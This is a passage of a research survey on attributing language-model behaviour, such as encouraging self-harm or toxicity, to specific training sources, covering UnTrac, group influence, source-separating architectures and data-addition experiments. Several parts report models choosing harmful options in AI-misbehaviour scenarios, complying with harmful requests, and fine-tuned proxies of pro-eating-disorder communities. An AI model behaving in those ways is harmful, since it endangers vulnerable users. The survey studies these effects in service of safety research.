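An investigator who suspects a particular forum needs to know how a model's behaviour would change if the forum's text had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without that text measures this directly, but every suspected forum would need its own training run. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) proposed UnTrac, an estimate that takes less compute. UnTrac trains a finished model to forget one dataset and then measures how the model's behaviour has changed.

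### Forgetting a dataset instead of retraining

Ordinary training moves a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on its training text. UnTrac moves them in the opposite direction, a procedure called gradient ascent. Each step is

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + η ∇L(zᵢ, θᵢ₋₁)

where zᵢ is a batch of text from the dataset and η is the learning rate. After T steps, the model predicts that dataset badly. The estimated influence of dataset Z on a set of test texts Z′ is the resulting rise in their loss:

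influence(Z) = L(Z′, θ_T) − L(Z′, θ₀)

For self-harm, the test texts would be replies that encourage it. A forum would get a high score if forgetting it made the model much less likely to produce those replies.

Isonuma and Titov show that influence functions approximate a single step of UnTrac. UnTrac takes many steps and recomputes the gradient at each one to account for changes in the model. In their tests, a single step gave poor estimates.

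UnTrac needs a separate run for each dataset. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one run because it trains the model to forget the test texts instead, then measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. The two versions give similar results if the forgetting run is short and uses large batches.

Forgetting a dataset might only disrupt the format of a model's answers. Isonuma and Titov checked for this by fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on four small invented datasets, two that matched the test's task and two that matched its answer format. UnTrac, like retraining, gave the highest scores to the datasets with the matching task, while format skewed the scores from several older methods. A method that is sensitive to format might attribute a reply to any forum just because the reply is chatty.

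### The comparison with retraining

The main test used OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million parameters. Isonuma and Titov trained it on eight datasets: general web pages (Pile-CC), pages linked from Reddit, news, Wikipedia, the technology forum Hacker News, stories selected from the web and two collections of books. They then retrained the model repeatedly, leaving out a different dataset each time.

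Each of these models trained for the same number of steps, so text from the other seven datasets replaced the omitted dataset. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing a dataset rather than deleting it. Isonuma and Titov chose this design because deletion also shortens training, which exaggerates the influence of large datasets.

They measured the loss on three sets of test texts: machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups, sentences with gender stereotypes about occupations, and false answers to factual questions. None of these sets concerns self-harm. The table gives the correlation between the datasets' estimated and measured influence, first with eight datasets of equal size and then with different sizes.

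| Method | Toxic text, equal / different | Gender bias, equal / different | False answers, equal / different |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.81 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 / −0.19 | 0.08 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.08 |
| Influence function | −0.07 / −0.34 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.25 / −0.36 |

UnTrac's correlations were positive in every test, unlike those of any older method. General web pages and one of the book collections had the most influence on toxic text. The eight datasets barely differed in their measured influence on bias and false answers, so the high correlations for bias come from ranking datasets that had nearly the same effect.

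The result for toxic text is weaker than it looks. Eight pairs of unrelated numbers will show a correlation of at least 0.42, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. Isonuma and Titov split the toxic texts into 13 parts and averaged the correlations, but every part depends on the same few retrained models. They also chose UnTrac's settings based on its results on toxic text. The correlation on toxic text was −0.15 with a simpler rule for updating the parameters.

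The loss on a toxic sentence also reflects how well a model predicts ordinary words, as Coalson and colleagues found when their influence scores selected harmless passages. Web pages and books might have ranked highest only because they teach a model general English. Measuring how often the model produces toxic text would have helped to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that these sources teach it toxic language.

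The smallest dataset in this test made up 5% of the training text, while a forum with 10,000 pages would make up about 0.0005% of Common Crawl's October 2026 archive. Isonuma and Titov do not consider their methods ready for practical use without more comparisons with retraining. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared UnTrac with retraining on a larger language model.

### Forgetting too much or too little

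Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, applied a related method to Llama 2 7B, a model more than 50 times as large. They made it forget 48 datasets, one at a time, and tested the resulting models on 31 benchmarks. Because Llama 2's training data is private, they took most of the text from RedPajama, an open imitation of the first Llama models' training data.

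The method alternates between making the model forget the target dataset and retraining it on other text to protect its other abilities. Forgetting Wikipedia's mathematics articles raised the model's perplexity on them from 5.6 to 28.1. Perplexity also rose from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics articles, but only from 5.4 to 6.1 on history articles.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a model with any of the datasets left out, so nobody knows whether these changes match the effect of removing them. Their stopping rule suggests that the method removes too much. They stop the forgetting when the model predicts the target text no better than the original model predicts a cut-up, shuffled version of it. A model that had never trained on Wikipedia's mathematics articles would still have learned English and some mathematics, so it would predict the real articles much better than scrambled ones.

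Their result most relevant to harmful behaviour is that the model scored better on safety after forgetting programming code. They had no retrained model for comparison, so the improvement could equally be a side effect of the forgetting procedure.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often confuse two goals. Untraining a set of examples means producing the model that would have resulted from training without them. Unlearning means removing the behaviour that the examples represent, including whatever the model learned about it from other text. In the paper's example, a model must forget one star and two circles from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained without these three still recognises circles, because many others remain in the dataset, but no longer recognises the star. A model that had unlearned the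 behaviour would fail on all circles and stars.

Whether a reply depends on a forum is a question about untraining, that is, how the model would behave if it had never trained on the forum. Gradient ascent does not reliably reproduce that behavior, because it can remove too much or too little. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model forget single Wikipedia articles. The model lost facts shared with related articles about as quickly as facts found only in the target article, whereas retraining without the article preserved the shared facts. If forgetting a forum similarly damages what the model learned elsewhere, UnTrac will overstate the forum's influence.

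*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports an experiment where unlearning removed too little of the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-Neo 1.3B on a set of examples, applied unlearning to the same examples and then tested the model on similar ones. The model did worse on these than before unlearning but better than before fine-tuning. Since the similar examples were not in the training data, fully undoing the fine-tuning would have returned the model to its original performance on them.

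*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", recommends that anyone claiming to have removed data's influence compare the result with a retrained model or a clearly stated substitute. UnTrac's small test did this, but the comparison requires the training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

### Two forums that teach the same thing

Zhao and colleagues found that some datasets affected the model in almost identical ways. For example, forgetting research papers on economics, quantitative finance or statistics changed its scores in patterns that correlated above 0.95. They infer that such datasets can largely substitute for one another in training. If so, retraining without one of them would make little difference, even though forgetting any of them changed the model.

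Forums can also substitute for each other. In a hypothetical example, researchers train four models, one with both forum A and forum B in its training data, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither, and count how often each model encourages self-harm.

| Forums in the training data | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2% |
| A only | 2% |
| B only | 2% |
| Neither | 0.5% |

Compared with training on both forums, removing either one does not change the rate, but removing both cuts it by 1.5 percentage points. This group effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is zero. An investigator who tested each forum alone would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

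If the researchers start with neither forum, summing the separate effects instead overestimates the combined effect. Adding A alone raises the rate by 1.5 points, and so does adding B alone. The sum is 3 points, but adding both raises the rate by only 1.5.

One response is to divide the group effect equally, which gives each forum 0.75 points. Averaging over the possible orders of removal gives the same figure. Removing the first forum, whether A or B, has no effect, and then removing the other cuts 1.5 points, so each forum averages 0.75. This average is the forum's Shapley value, a standard way to share out a joint result.

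The division is fair because the forums play identical roles, but no deletion would lower the rate by 0.75 percentage points, from 2% to 1.25%. A company deciding whether to delete forum A needs to know that deleting it alone would not lower the rate, but deleting both forums would. Shapley values also require much more computation as the number of sources grows. With 20 forums, there are more than a million combinations to train on and test.

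UnTrac would probably give yet another result. If the model learned the same attitude from both forums, forgetting either one would weaken that attitude, so both would receive positive scores. These scores could show that both forums contain text capable of teaching the behaviour, but they would wrongly predict that removing A alone makes the model safer.

Redundancy also causes problems for methods that score single documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictitious facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. Redundant and distracting documents consistently made attribution less accurate. Counting a forum's high-scoring posts is therefore a poor way to estimate its effect.

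### Adding interactions to influence scores

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, published in May, extend influence functions to groups. Let S be the documents to remove and f the loss on a harmful reply. Their estimate of the change in f is

(1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

where u_S is the sum of H⁻¹ ∇L(m, θ) over all documents m in S, and N and H mean the same as in the ordinary influence function. Dividing u_S by N gives the estimated movement of the parameters when S is removed. H_f is the curvature matrix of f.

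The first term is the usual sum of separate scores. The second contains a contribution from every pair of documents in the group. If f curves upwards and two documents move the parameters in similar directions, the pair's contribution is positive, so removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate scores.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and removing either of two forums moves it by 1. Moving the parameter by d raises the loss on a harmful reply by 0.1d + 0.5d². Removing one forum therefore raises the loss by 0.6. Removing both moves the parameter by 2 and raises the loss by 2.2, which is 1.0 more than the two separate effects combined. Ordinary influence scores use only the 0.1d term, so they predict a rise of 0.2 for removing both.

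Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. They removed groups of similar examples because ordinary scores tend to fail on such groups. Their method had the highest rank correlation in all six cases, up to 0.67 above the ordinary sum. But none of the models was a language model, and the largest was ResNet-9, a small image classifier.

They used the method with Llama 3.1 8B, but to choose training data rather than to predict the effect of removing it. They selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning. The resulting models scored 66.9 on average over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores. This suggests that high-scoring examples often repeat one another in language data too. The experiment did not test whether the method can predict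 how a language model would behave if it were trained without a forum's data.

The formula also assumes that the parameter movements caused by separate removals add up. This may not hold for two forums that teach the same thing. If only one is removed, the other's posts could keep the relevant parameters almost where they were. Removing both might then move the parameters much further than the two separate removals combined. Heo and colleagues tried adding an earlier correction for this problem, but it either made little difference or made the estimates considerably worse.

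### Retraining a small language model on subsets

Later work has retrained language models to test interactions between documents. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on different subsets of a 10-billion-token pool from Common Crawl. They tried to predict how well each version would answer questions about science, common knowledge and reasoning. Their method, also called GRASP, adds up the documents' relevance scores and then adjusts the total for similarities between documents.

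Across five sets of questions, GRASP's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the retrained models' results. The best competing method, TracIn, reached 0.17. Without the adjustment for interactions, GRASP's correlation was 0.09.

The benefit shrank when the subsets left out less data. The table shows results for one set of science questions.

| Share of the data kept | Sum of separate scores | GRASP |
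|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.29 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 99% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

When researchers removed only 1% of the data, allowing for interactions made no difference. Min and colleagues explain that such a small removal changes the model so little that the separate effects are nearly additive. A single forum would make up far less than 1% of a web corpus, so GRASP would probably improve little on simply adding the effects.

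Redundancy could still matter for small forums. A correlation of 0.21 is too low to show that the separate effects add up. Thousands of documents may also help a model answer science questions, whereas a rare behaviour might have only a few sources. In the two-forum example, the group effect would be the same whether the forums made up 10% of the corpus or 0.001%.

### Opposing effects within a forum

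Opposite effects within a group can also cancel in the sum. Suppose a forum contains 500 posts promoting an eating disorder and 500 posts about wanting to recover. In a large test, each post promoting the disorder raises the expected number of harmful replies by one, and each post about recovery lowers it by one. The forum's total effect is zero, as it would be if none of the posts had any effect. Deleting the whole forum would leave the expected number unchanged, but deleting only the posts that promote the disorder would reduce it by 500.

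*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting such structure. The method divides a group of training examples into clusters whose members push the model in similar directions, and estimates each cluster's contribution separately. These contributions still add up to the ordinary group score. The method then adjusts each cluster's weight to account for the curvature of the removed examples' loss, which the ordinary score ignores.

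In one test on handwritten digits, 100 random groups of training images were each split into two clusters. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on the model's accuracy for several digits. Across all the groups, the two clusters' patterns of influence were mostly unrelated. Groups whose members differed more in their influence tended to have less accurate total scores.

Adjusting the weights made the predicted effect sizes more accurate. R², the share of variation the predictions explained, rose from 0.89 to 0.95 for a simple classifier of dog and fish images, and from 0.97 to 0.98 for a small neural network. Both models were tiny compared with any chatbot. Choi and colleagues checked their estimates against the same kind of direct calculation that Grosse and colleagues used, rather than against models retrained without the removed groups.

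The same approach might help researchers find posts within a forum that have opposing influences on the model, although nobody appears to have tried it on forum text. The clusters would depend on how posts affect the model, so they might not match how a moderator would sort posts into harmful and supportive.

### Models that keep sources separate

All these methods estimate a source's contribution after training has mixed it with everything else. Ghosal and colleagues instead designed a natively unlearnable language model (NULL), which keeps part of each source's contribution separate from the start.

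The design changes the part of each layer that processes information through many small units called neurons. Some neurons form a shared backbone that is active for every document, and the rest form a pool of "sinks". A random number generator uses each source's name to pick its own combination of sinks. When the model trains on that source, it uses only those sinks and the backbone.

Developers don't specify what the sinks store. Suppose only one article states a fact. The backbone is active for every article, so other articles constantly interfere as it learns the fact. The article's sinks are active much less often, so they learn the fact first. After that, training no longer changes the backbone to store it. Information that many sources repeat still accumulates in the backbone. To remove a source, developers switch off its combination of sinks without changing any parameters.

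Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Giving every article its own set of neurons would have made the model impossibly large, so the articles shared a pool of 8,000 sinks in each layer, alongside 500 backbone neurons. Each article used 100 of the sinks in each layer. Two articles therefore share about one sink per layer on average, although about 75,000 articles use each sink.

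To test removal, they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article and asked the model to fill in missing facts. They compared the results with those of a model trained without the target articles. Both models lost the facts that no other text could supply, but kept those that appeared in several articles or that a model could infer from other information.

In a second test, they divided C4 into 5,000 clusters by topic and added the seven Harry Potter books as another source. Switching off the books' sinks raised the model's loss on the books to the level of a model that had never trained on them. After further training on some of the books' text, it learned the rest no faster than the model that had never trained on the books. By contrast, a standard model that had been made to forget the books recovered its knowledge of them within 10 training steps. The new design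 did not measurably lower scores on four general benchmarks, where it averaged 0.560 compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model.

If the design worked as well for attitudes as for factual knowledge, researchers could estimate a forum's effect by comparing the model's replies with that forum's sinks on and off. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this use but leave it to future work. They tested factual knowledge in base models and do not know whether sources would remain separate after post-training.

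The two-forum example would be difficult even for this model. If both forums taught the same attitude, that attitude might end up in the backbone. Switching off forum A's sinks would then correctly show that removing A alone changes nothing. But switching off both forums' sinks might also change nothing, even though retraining without both would cut the rate to 0.5%. Ghosal and colleagues switched off only one source at a time in both case studies. Treating the two forums as a single source might solve the problem, but developers would have to group them before training.

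### Models that name their sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, published in March, took a different approach. They trained models to name the dataset behind a reply. Their method, DebugLM, gives every dataset a tag and trains the model on two versions of each example. One version is the ordinary request and response. In the other, a special marker comes before the request and the dataset's tag follows the response. The total loss is

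L = L_ordinary + β L_tagged

where β sets the weight of the tagged version. Users see normal replies, but a developer who adds the marker to a request gets a reply followed by a tag.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B with five post-training datasets: facts about fictional authors, medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, examples about safety, and questions about dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on the first four and used reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards, for the last. On new questions from the same datasets, the models gave the correct tag about 96% of the time. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier without access to the models' internals was correct about 98% of the time.

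That comparison shows why a tag is weak evidence that a reply depends on the tagged dataset. The classifier does well because the five datasets cover recognisably different subjects, and the tagged models may rely on the same differences. Mo and colleagues did not remove a dataset and retrain a model to see whether the replies tagged with that dataset would change. In the two-forum example, DebugLM might tag a harmful reply as coming from forum A even though the model would have given the same reply without training on forum A.

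The method did have an advantage when replies were very short. When Mo and colleagues told the models to answer some questions with a single letter, methods that compared the answer with training text mostly failed, while the models still usually gave the right tag. A model can use the question and its own internal activity, as well as the answer, to produce the tag.

Another test used questions that required information from two sources. Both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled replies more than 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for the classifier. This measure does not penalise extra, incorrect tags, so it may overstate both methods' accuracy.

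DebugLM can also make a model refuse requests related to a chosen dataset. In tests, the models refused nearly all questions from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others. But they had only learned to refuse when they saw the matching tag, and they still retained what they had learned from the dataset. So comparing replies with refusal turned on and off would not estimate what the dataset contributed.

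Neither design can trace the replies of chatbots that are already trained. An ordinary model has no sinks to switch off for a given forum, and adding some later would not separate what training has already mixed. DebugLM needs the tags during training. Developers could teach a finished model to tag text from different forums, but the model would be learning to recognise the forums' subjects and style, which a separate classifier can already do.

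For future models, developers would have to label a forum's pages before anyone suspected the forum of causing harm. Web addresses could provide the labels automatically. C4 has 15.7 million domains, fewer than three times the number of sources in the Wikipedia experiment, but Mo and colleagues do not know whether DebugLM would work with millions of tags. With these labels, two forums with the same attitudes would also count as separate sources.

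## Training models on a known community

Attribution methods start from a finished model and estimate what each source contributed. Researchers can also add a community's posts to a model's training text and compare the result with a model trained without them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in pretraining with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few restrictions on what people post. They measured toxicity, not self-harm encouragement. Researchers at the University of Southern California have trained models on posts from eating-disorder communities, which are much closer to self-harm encouragement, but those models had already finished pretraining.

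### Adding 4chan posts to pretraining

Li and colleagues trained several versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, from scratch. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added posts from one political board on 4chan in steps of five percentage points, up to 25% of the training text. This increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each step, with different random seeds.

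C4 served as the clean text because its developers had filtered it for toxic material, as is usual. A similar experiment on self-harm would need a different clean text, because C4 includes pages that encourage self-harm.

To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups. RealToxicityPrompts, by Gehman and colleagues, contains unfinished passages that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Perspective API scored the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

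The base models became more toxic when trained on 4chan posts. When the posts made up 10% of the training text, the toxicity score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The ToxiGen score kept rising until the posts made up 20% of the text. Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks hardly changed.

### The reversal after post-training

Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Two were standard kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the DPO loss is

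loss = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model before DPO began, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

They also tried instructing the model to be respectful, and steering it, which means shifting its internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table compares the clean model with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts.

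| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

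After every treatment, the model that had trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model. Supervised fine-tuning left only a small gap between them, but it lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by 11.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the clean model. After DPO, the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half the clean model's. The two models predicted ordinary web text about equally well after DPO, so the 4chan model did not become less toxic by getting worse at modeling language.

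Toxicity after DPO was about the same with 15% 4chan posts as with 10%. With 20%, it rose but stayed below the clean model's.

An investigator who tested only the base models would conclude that 4chan posts make a model more toxic, while one who tested only the models after DPO would conclude that they make it less toxic. The comparison after DPO matters more for chatbot users because they talk to post-trained models. If a pro-suicide forum had a similar effect, deleting it from the corpus could make a chatbot's replies worse.

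### Why toxic text might help

Earlier research found that preference training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so post-training can suppress it without disturbing much else.

Their account treats each feature of text, such as toxicity, as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

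E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. Two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0, two at 60 degrees have 0.5, and two along the same line have 1. If the direction for toxicity overlapped heavily with the one for informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity would also make it more formal.

They first tested this idea in a tiny model with four dimensions, trained on 12 artificial sequences from three sources. When they made one source rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As they added more data from that source, the entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8. This result links a feature's frequency to its separability, but the sequences had no meaning, harmful or otherwise.

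The researchers tested Olmo-1B with probes, simple classifiers that try to identify a feature from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on data with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and steering relies on such heads.

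The steering results fit this account. Weak steering lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score much further than the clean model's and did little damage to either model. Strong steering is harder to interpret because it did considerably more damage to the 4chan model's general ability to predict text, which could explain some of that model's very low toxicity.

The probe evidence has two gaps. Li and colleagues compared only the models with 0% and 25% 4chan posts, while toxicity after treatment was lowest at around 10% to 15%. Without probes at the percentages in between, we can't tell whether separability follows the same curve. The statistical comparison also appears to treat the attention heads as the sample. If so, it doesn't show how much the average would vary between training runs.

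Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe pages and began adding treated harmful material at different points. The treatment included rewriting harmful pages to explain the danger and turning the worst ones into requests with refusals. Probes separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly the earlier this material was added. The base model trained only on safe pages was the most likely to complete harmful requests. However, the explanations and refusals, which posts on a pro-ana forum lack, may have helped more than the harmful content did.

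A model trained on a self-harm forum might also learn a clear direction for the subject of self-harm but not for encouragement of it. Posts from 4chan differ from C4 in tone, so a model can easily learn to separate hostile text from the rest, but pro-ana posts are much harder to tell from posts that support recovery. If post-training then suppressed the direction for the subject, the chatbot would avoid people who need support.

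### A small model and a very large dose

A model whose training data was 10% 4chan posts trained on roughly two billion tokens from a single board. That 10% is about 20,000 times the share of a Common Crawl archive that the 10,000-page forum in the earlier example would make up. Li and colleagues chose such high shares to be sure of finding the point where adding more toxic text stops helping. They do not recommend 25%, and they expect the best share to differ for other models.

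The models were also small and trained briefly. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains nearly 300 times as many tokens as the clean model's. A larger model has more dimensions and might represent toxicity distinctly without any added posts, which would reduce the benefit of adding them.

The benefit might also have come partly from something other than the toxicity of the 4chan posts. Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text constant, so every model with 4chan posts trained on more text in total. They compared models after equal amounts of training only on a test of general knowledge, where the scores were similar. An extra tenth of training seems unlikely to halve toxicity after DPO. But the added posts also contained slang, short replies and arguments between strangers, which might have helped. Adding the same number of posts from a civil forum would have tested this.

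### Whether the reversal happens elsewhere

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reversal with a smaller share of added data and a different harm. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving badly. The base model chose the harmful option in 51% of test scenarios, up from 45% without those documents. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it chose harmful options less often than the model trained without them. The researchers suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may also apply.

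That reversal depended on when the researchers added the documents. When they added them only towards the end of pretraining, some models stayed worse after post-training. They did only one training run per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The initial rise from 45% to 51% appeared only on questions that matched the invented documents.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used a better-matched design. They continued pretraining one partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B in six ways, each with 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and criticism of those replies. All six models then went through identical post-training, which the researchers repeated with three random seeds.

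After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the model whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 24.0 points in the one whose pretraining ended with safety text. This protective effect disappeared when the safety text came earlier in pretraining, and almost disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of the whole. Pretraining text can therefore change how a model responds to post-training even when the total amount of text is equal, although this source, too, included criticism of the harmful replies.

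Li and colleagues found that training on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection, made a model much less toxic, while Lu and colleagues found that training on pairs from the same collection made models comply with more harmful requests. A chatbot could similarly become both more polite and more willing to assist self-harm, and a toxicity score would reflect only the improvement in politeness.

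Harmful effects can also survive further training. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four finished chatbot models on about 1.2 million tokens of posts from Twitter (now X). They trained one version of each model on short, very popular posts and another on an equal amount of text from long posts that nobody had liked or shared. They then trained all the models on 5,000 example instructions.

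For Llama 3 8B, the risk score on a set of harmful requests was 88.8 after training on the popular posts and 68.0 after training on the unpopular ones, compared with 61.4 for the original model. On a personality questionnaire, the psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with the popular posts and to 39.7 with the unpopular ones, so about half the increase was not due to popularity.

These models had already been through post-training before they were trained on the posts, and the later training on example instructions included no preference training. Supervised fine-tuning alone also produced only a small reversal in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the two results are compatible. Neither shows how posts from a self-harm forum, scattered thinly through pretraining data, would affect a typical chatbot.

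### Models tuned on eating-disorder communities

The USC group wanted to study online communities without questioning their members. In *Characterizing Online Eating Disorder Communities with Large Language Models* (Chu, Karnati and colleagues, 2024), they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 1.6 million tweets from groups of users who often shared one another's posts. USC Viterbi's *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse* (2024) describes the resulting model as a proxy for a community.

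The researchers trained a single model on tweets from all five communities in the study: eating disorders, keto and dieting, weight-loss drugs, healthy lifestyles, and body image. Each training example named the community its tweet came from. The researchers then prompted the model to write 100 tweets in each community's voice on each of 26 topics, including dieting, body image and recovery. GPT-4 rated 70.5% of the tweets in the eating-disorder community's voice as harmful, compared with 39.5% to 49.2% for the other communities.

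The percentages are unreliable. An expert reviewed 200 of the generated tweets and agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of them. GPT-4 caught 84% of the tweets that the expert considered harmful and correctly cleared 67% of the rest. Together, these figures imply that the expert considered only about 6% to 18% of the sample harmful and that GPT-4 flagged around 40%, so most of its flags were false alarms. The ranking of the communities is more credible if GPT-4 made similar mistakes for all of them.

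The paper also gives no results for Llama 2 before fine-tuning. Because every request named both a community and a topic, the original model might have written some harmful tweets by playing the role. The difference between communities could come partly from the tweets used for fine-tuning and partly from what Llama 2 already associated with the words "eating disorder".

The group's later study, by Chu and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 and compared each with an untuned model that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. An expert in online eating-disorder content judged the fine-tuned copy's tweet closer to the community in 248 of 300 pairs of generated tweets, so fine-tuning captured something that the examples in the prompt did not.

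The tuned copies also did more than repeat their training tweets. The researchers discarded generated tweets that closely matched a real one, and they asked about topics whose keywords appeared in few of the training tweets. The tuned copies still reproduced the mix of harmful themes in the real tweets better than the untuned model did. However, that comparison is based on few examples. Two experts labelled 360 real and generated tweets, agreed on a category of harm for only 41, and often disagreed on whether a tweet was harmful.

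The copy tuned on the pro-eating-disorder community had a high numerical score on the screening questionnaire and met all three yes-or-no criteria for high risk. The copy tuned on the keto and dieting community had the second-highest score and also met all three criteria, while the copy tuned on critics of eating-disorder content met none. A model can therefore learn to express risky attitudes from a community that doesn't openly promote eating disorders, which makes it harder to attribute a chatbot's harmful dieting advice to a pro-ana forum in particular.

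Neither study tested whether a tuned model would encourage disordered eating outside the community's voice, when an ordinary user asked for help.

### Text that can cause a behaviour and text that did

An experiment that adds a community's posts to a model's training text can show that the posts can produce a behaviour, but not that they produced it in another model.

Let f stand for the share of replies that encourage self-harm after training on a given body of text. An experiment that adds forum F to clean text C measures

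f(C + F) − f(C)

For a deployed chatbot with training data D, which includes the forum, the forum's effect is

f(D) − f(D without F)

The two differences can be far apart because the rest of the training data is different. In the earlier example of two forums that teach the same attitude, adding forum A to data with neither forum makes harmful replies more common, so forum A can cause the behaviour. Removing it from data that contains both changes nothing, because forum B still teaches that attitude.

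Post-training can also change a source's effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 4chan posts made the base model more toxic but the DPO-trained model less toxic, so a finding that a source can cause a behaviour holds only for a particular kind of training. Likewise, if a small amount of forum posts has no effect on one model, the same posts could still affect a larger model or one with different post-training.

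Experiments that add a community's posts to training data provide evidence that a model can absorb the community's attitudes. To test whether a particular chatbot did so, researchers would have to compare versions of it trained with and without the forum's posts. The posts would have to make up their real share of the training data, and the other data and the post-training would have to be the same in both versions. Only the chatbot's developer has the data to do this.

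## Experiments that filter pretraining data

Researchers can also remove one type of text from the pretraining data and compare the resulting model with one trained on all of it. They have done this with toxic pages, unsafe pages in general, biology relevant to weapons, medicine, and writing about AI, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. None of these experiments removed self-harm text alone or reported how often the models encouraged self-harm, so any conclusions about pro-suicide and pro-eating-disorder forums rest on analogy. *Towards Safer Pretraining* labelled self-harm pages but did not train a model without them.

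### Toxic pages

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from C4 and from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective API to score how likely each page was to be toxic and removed pages that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes many more pages.

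The models were tested in three ways. In the first test, they continued prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and Perspective API was used to count the toxic continuations. For the other two, they were fine-tuned to recognise hateful and offensive statements and to answer questions on a wide range of subjects. The table shows how the results changed relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Threshold | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
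|---|---|---|---|---|
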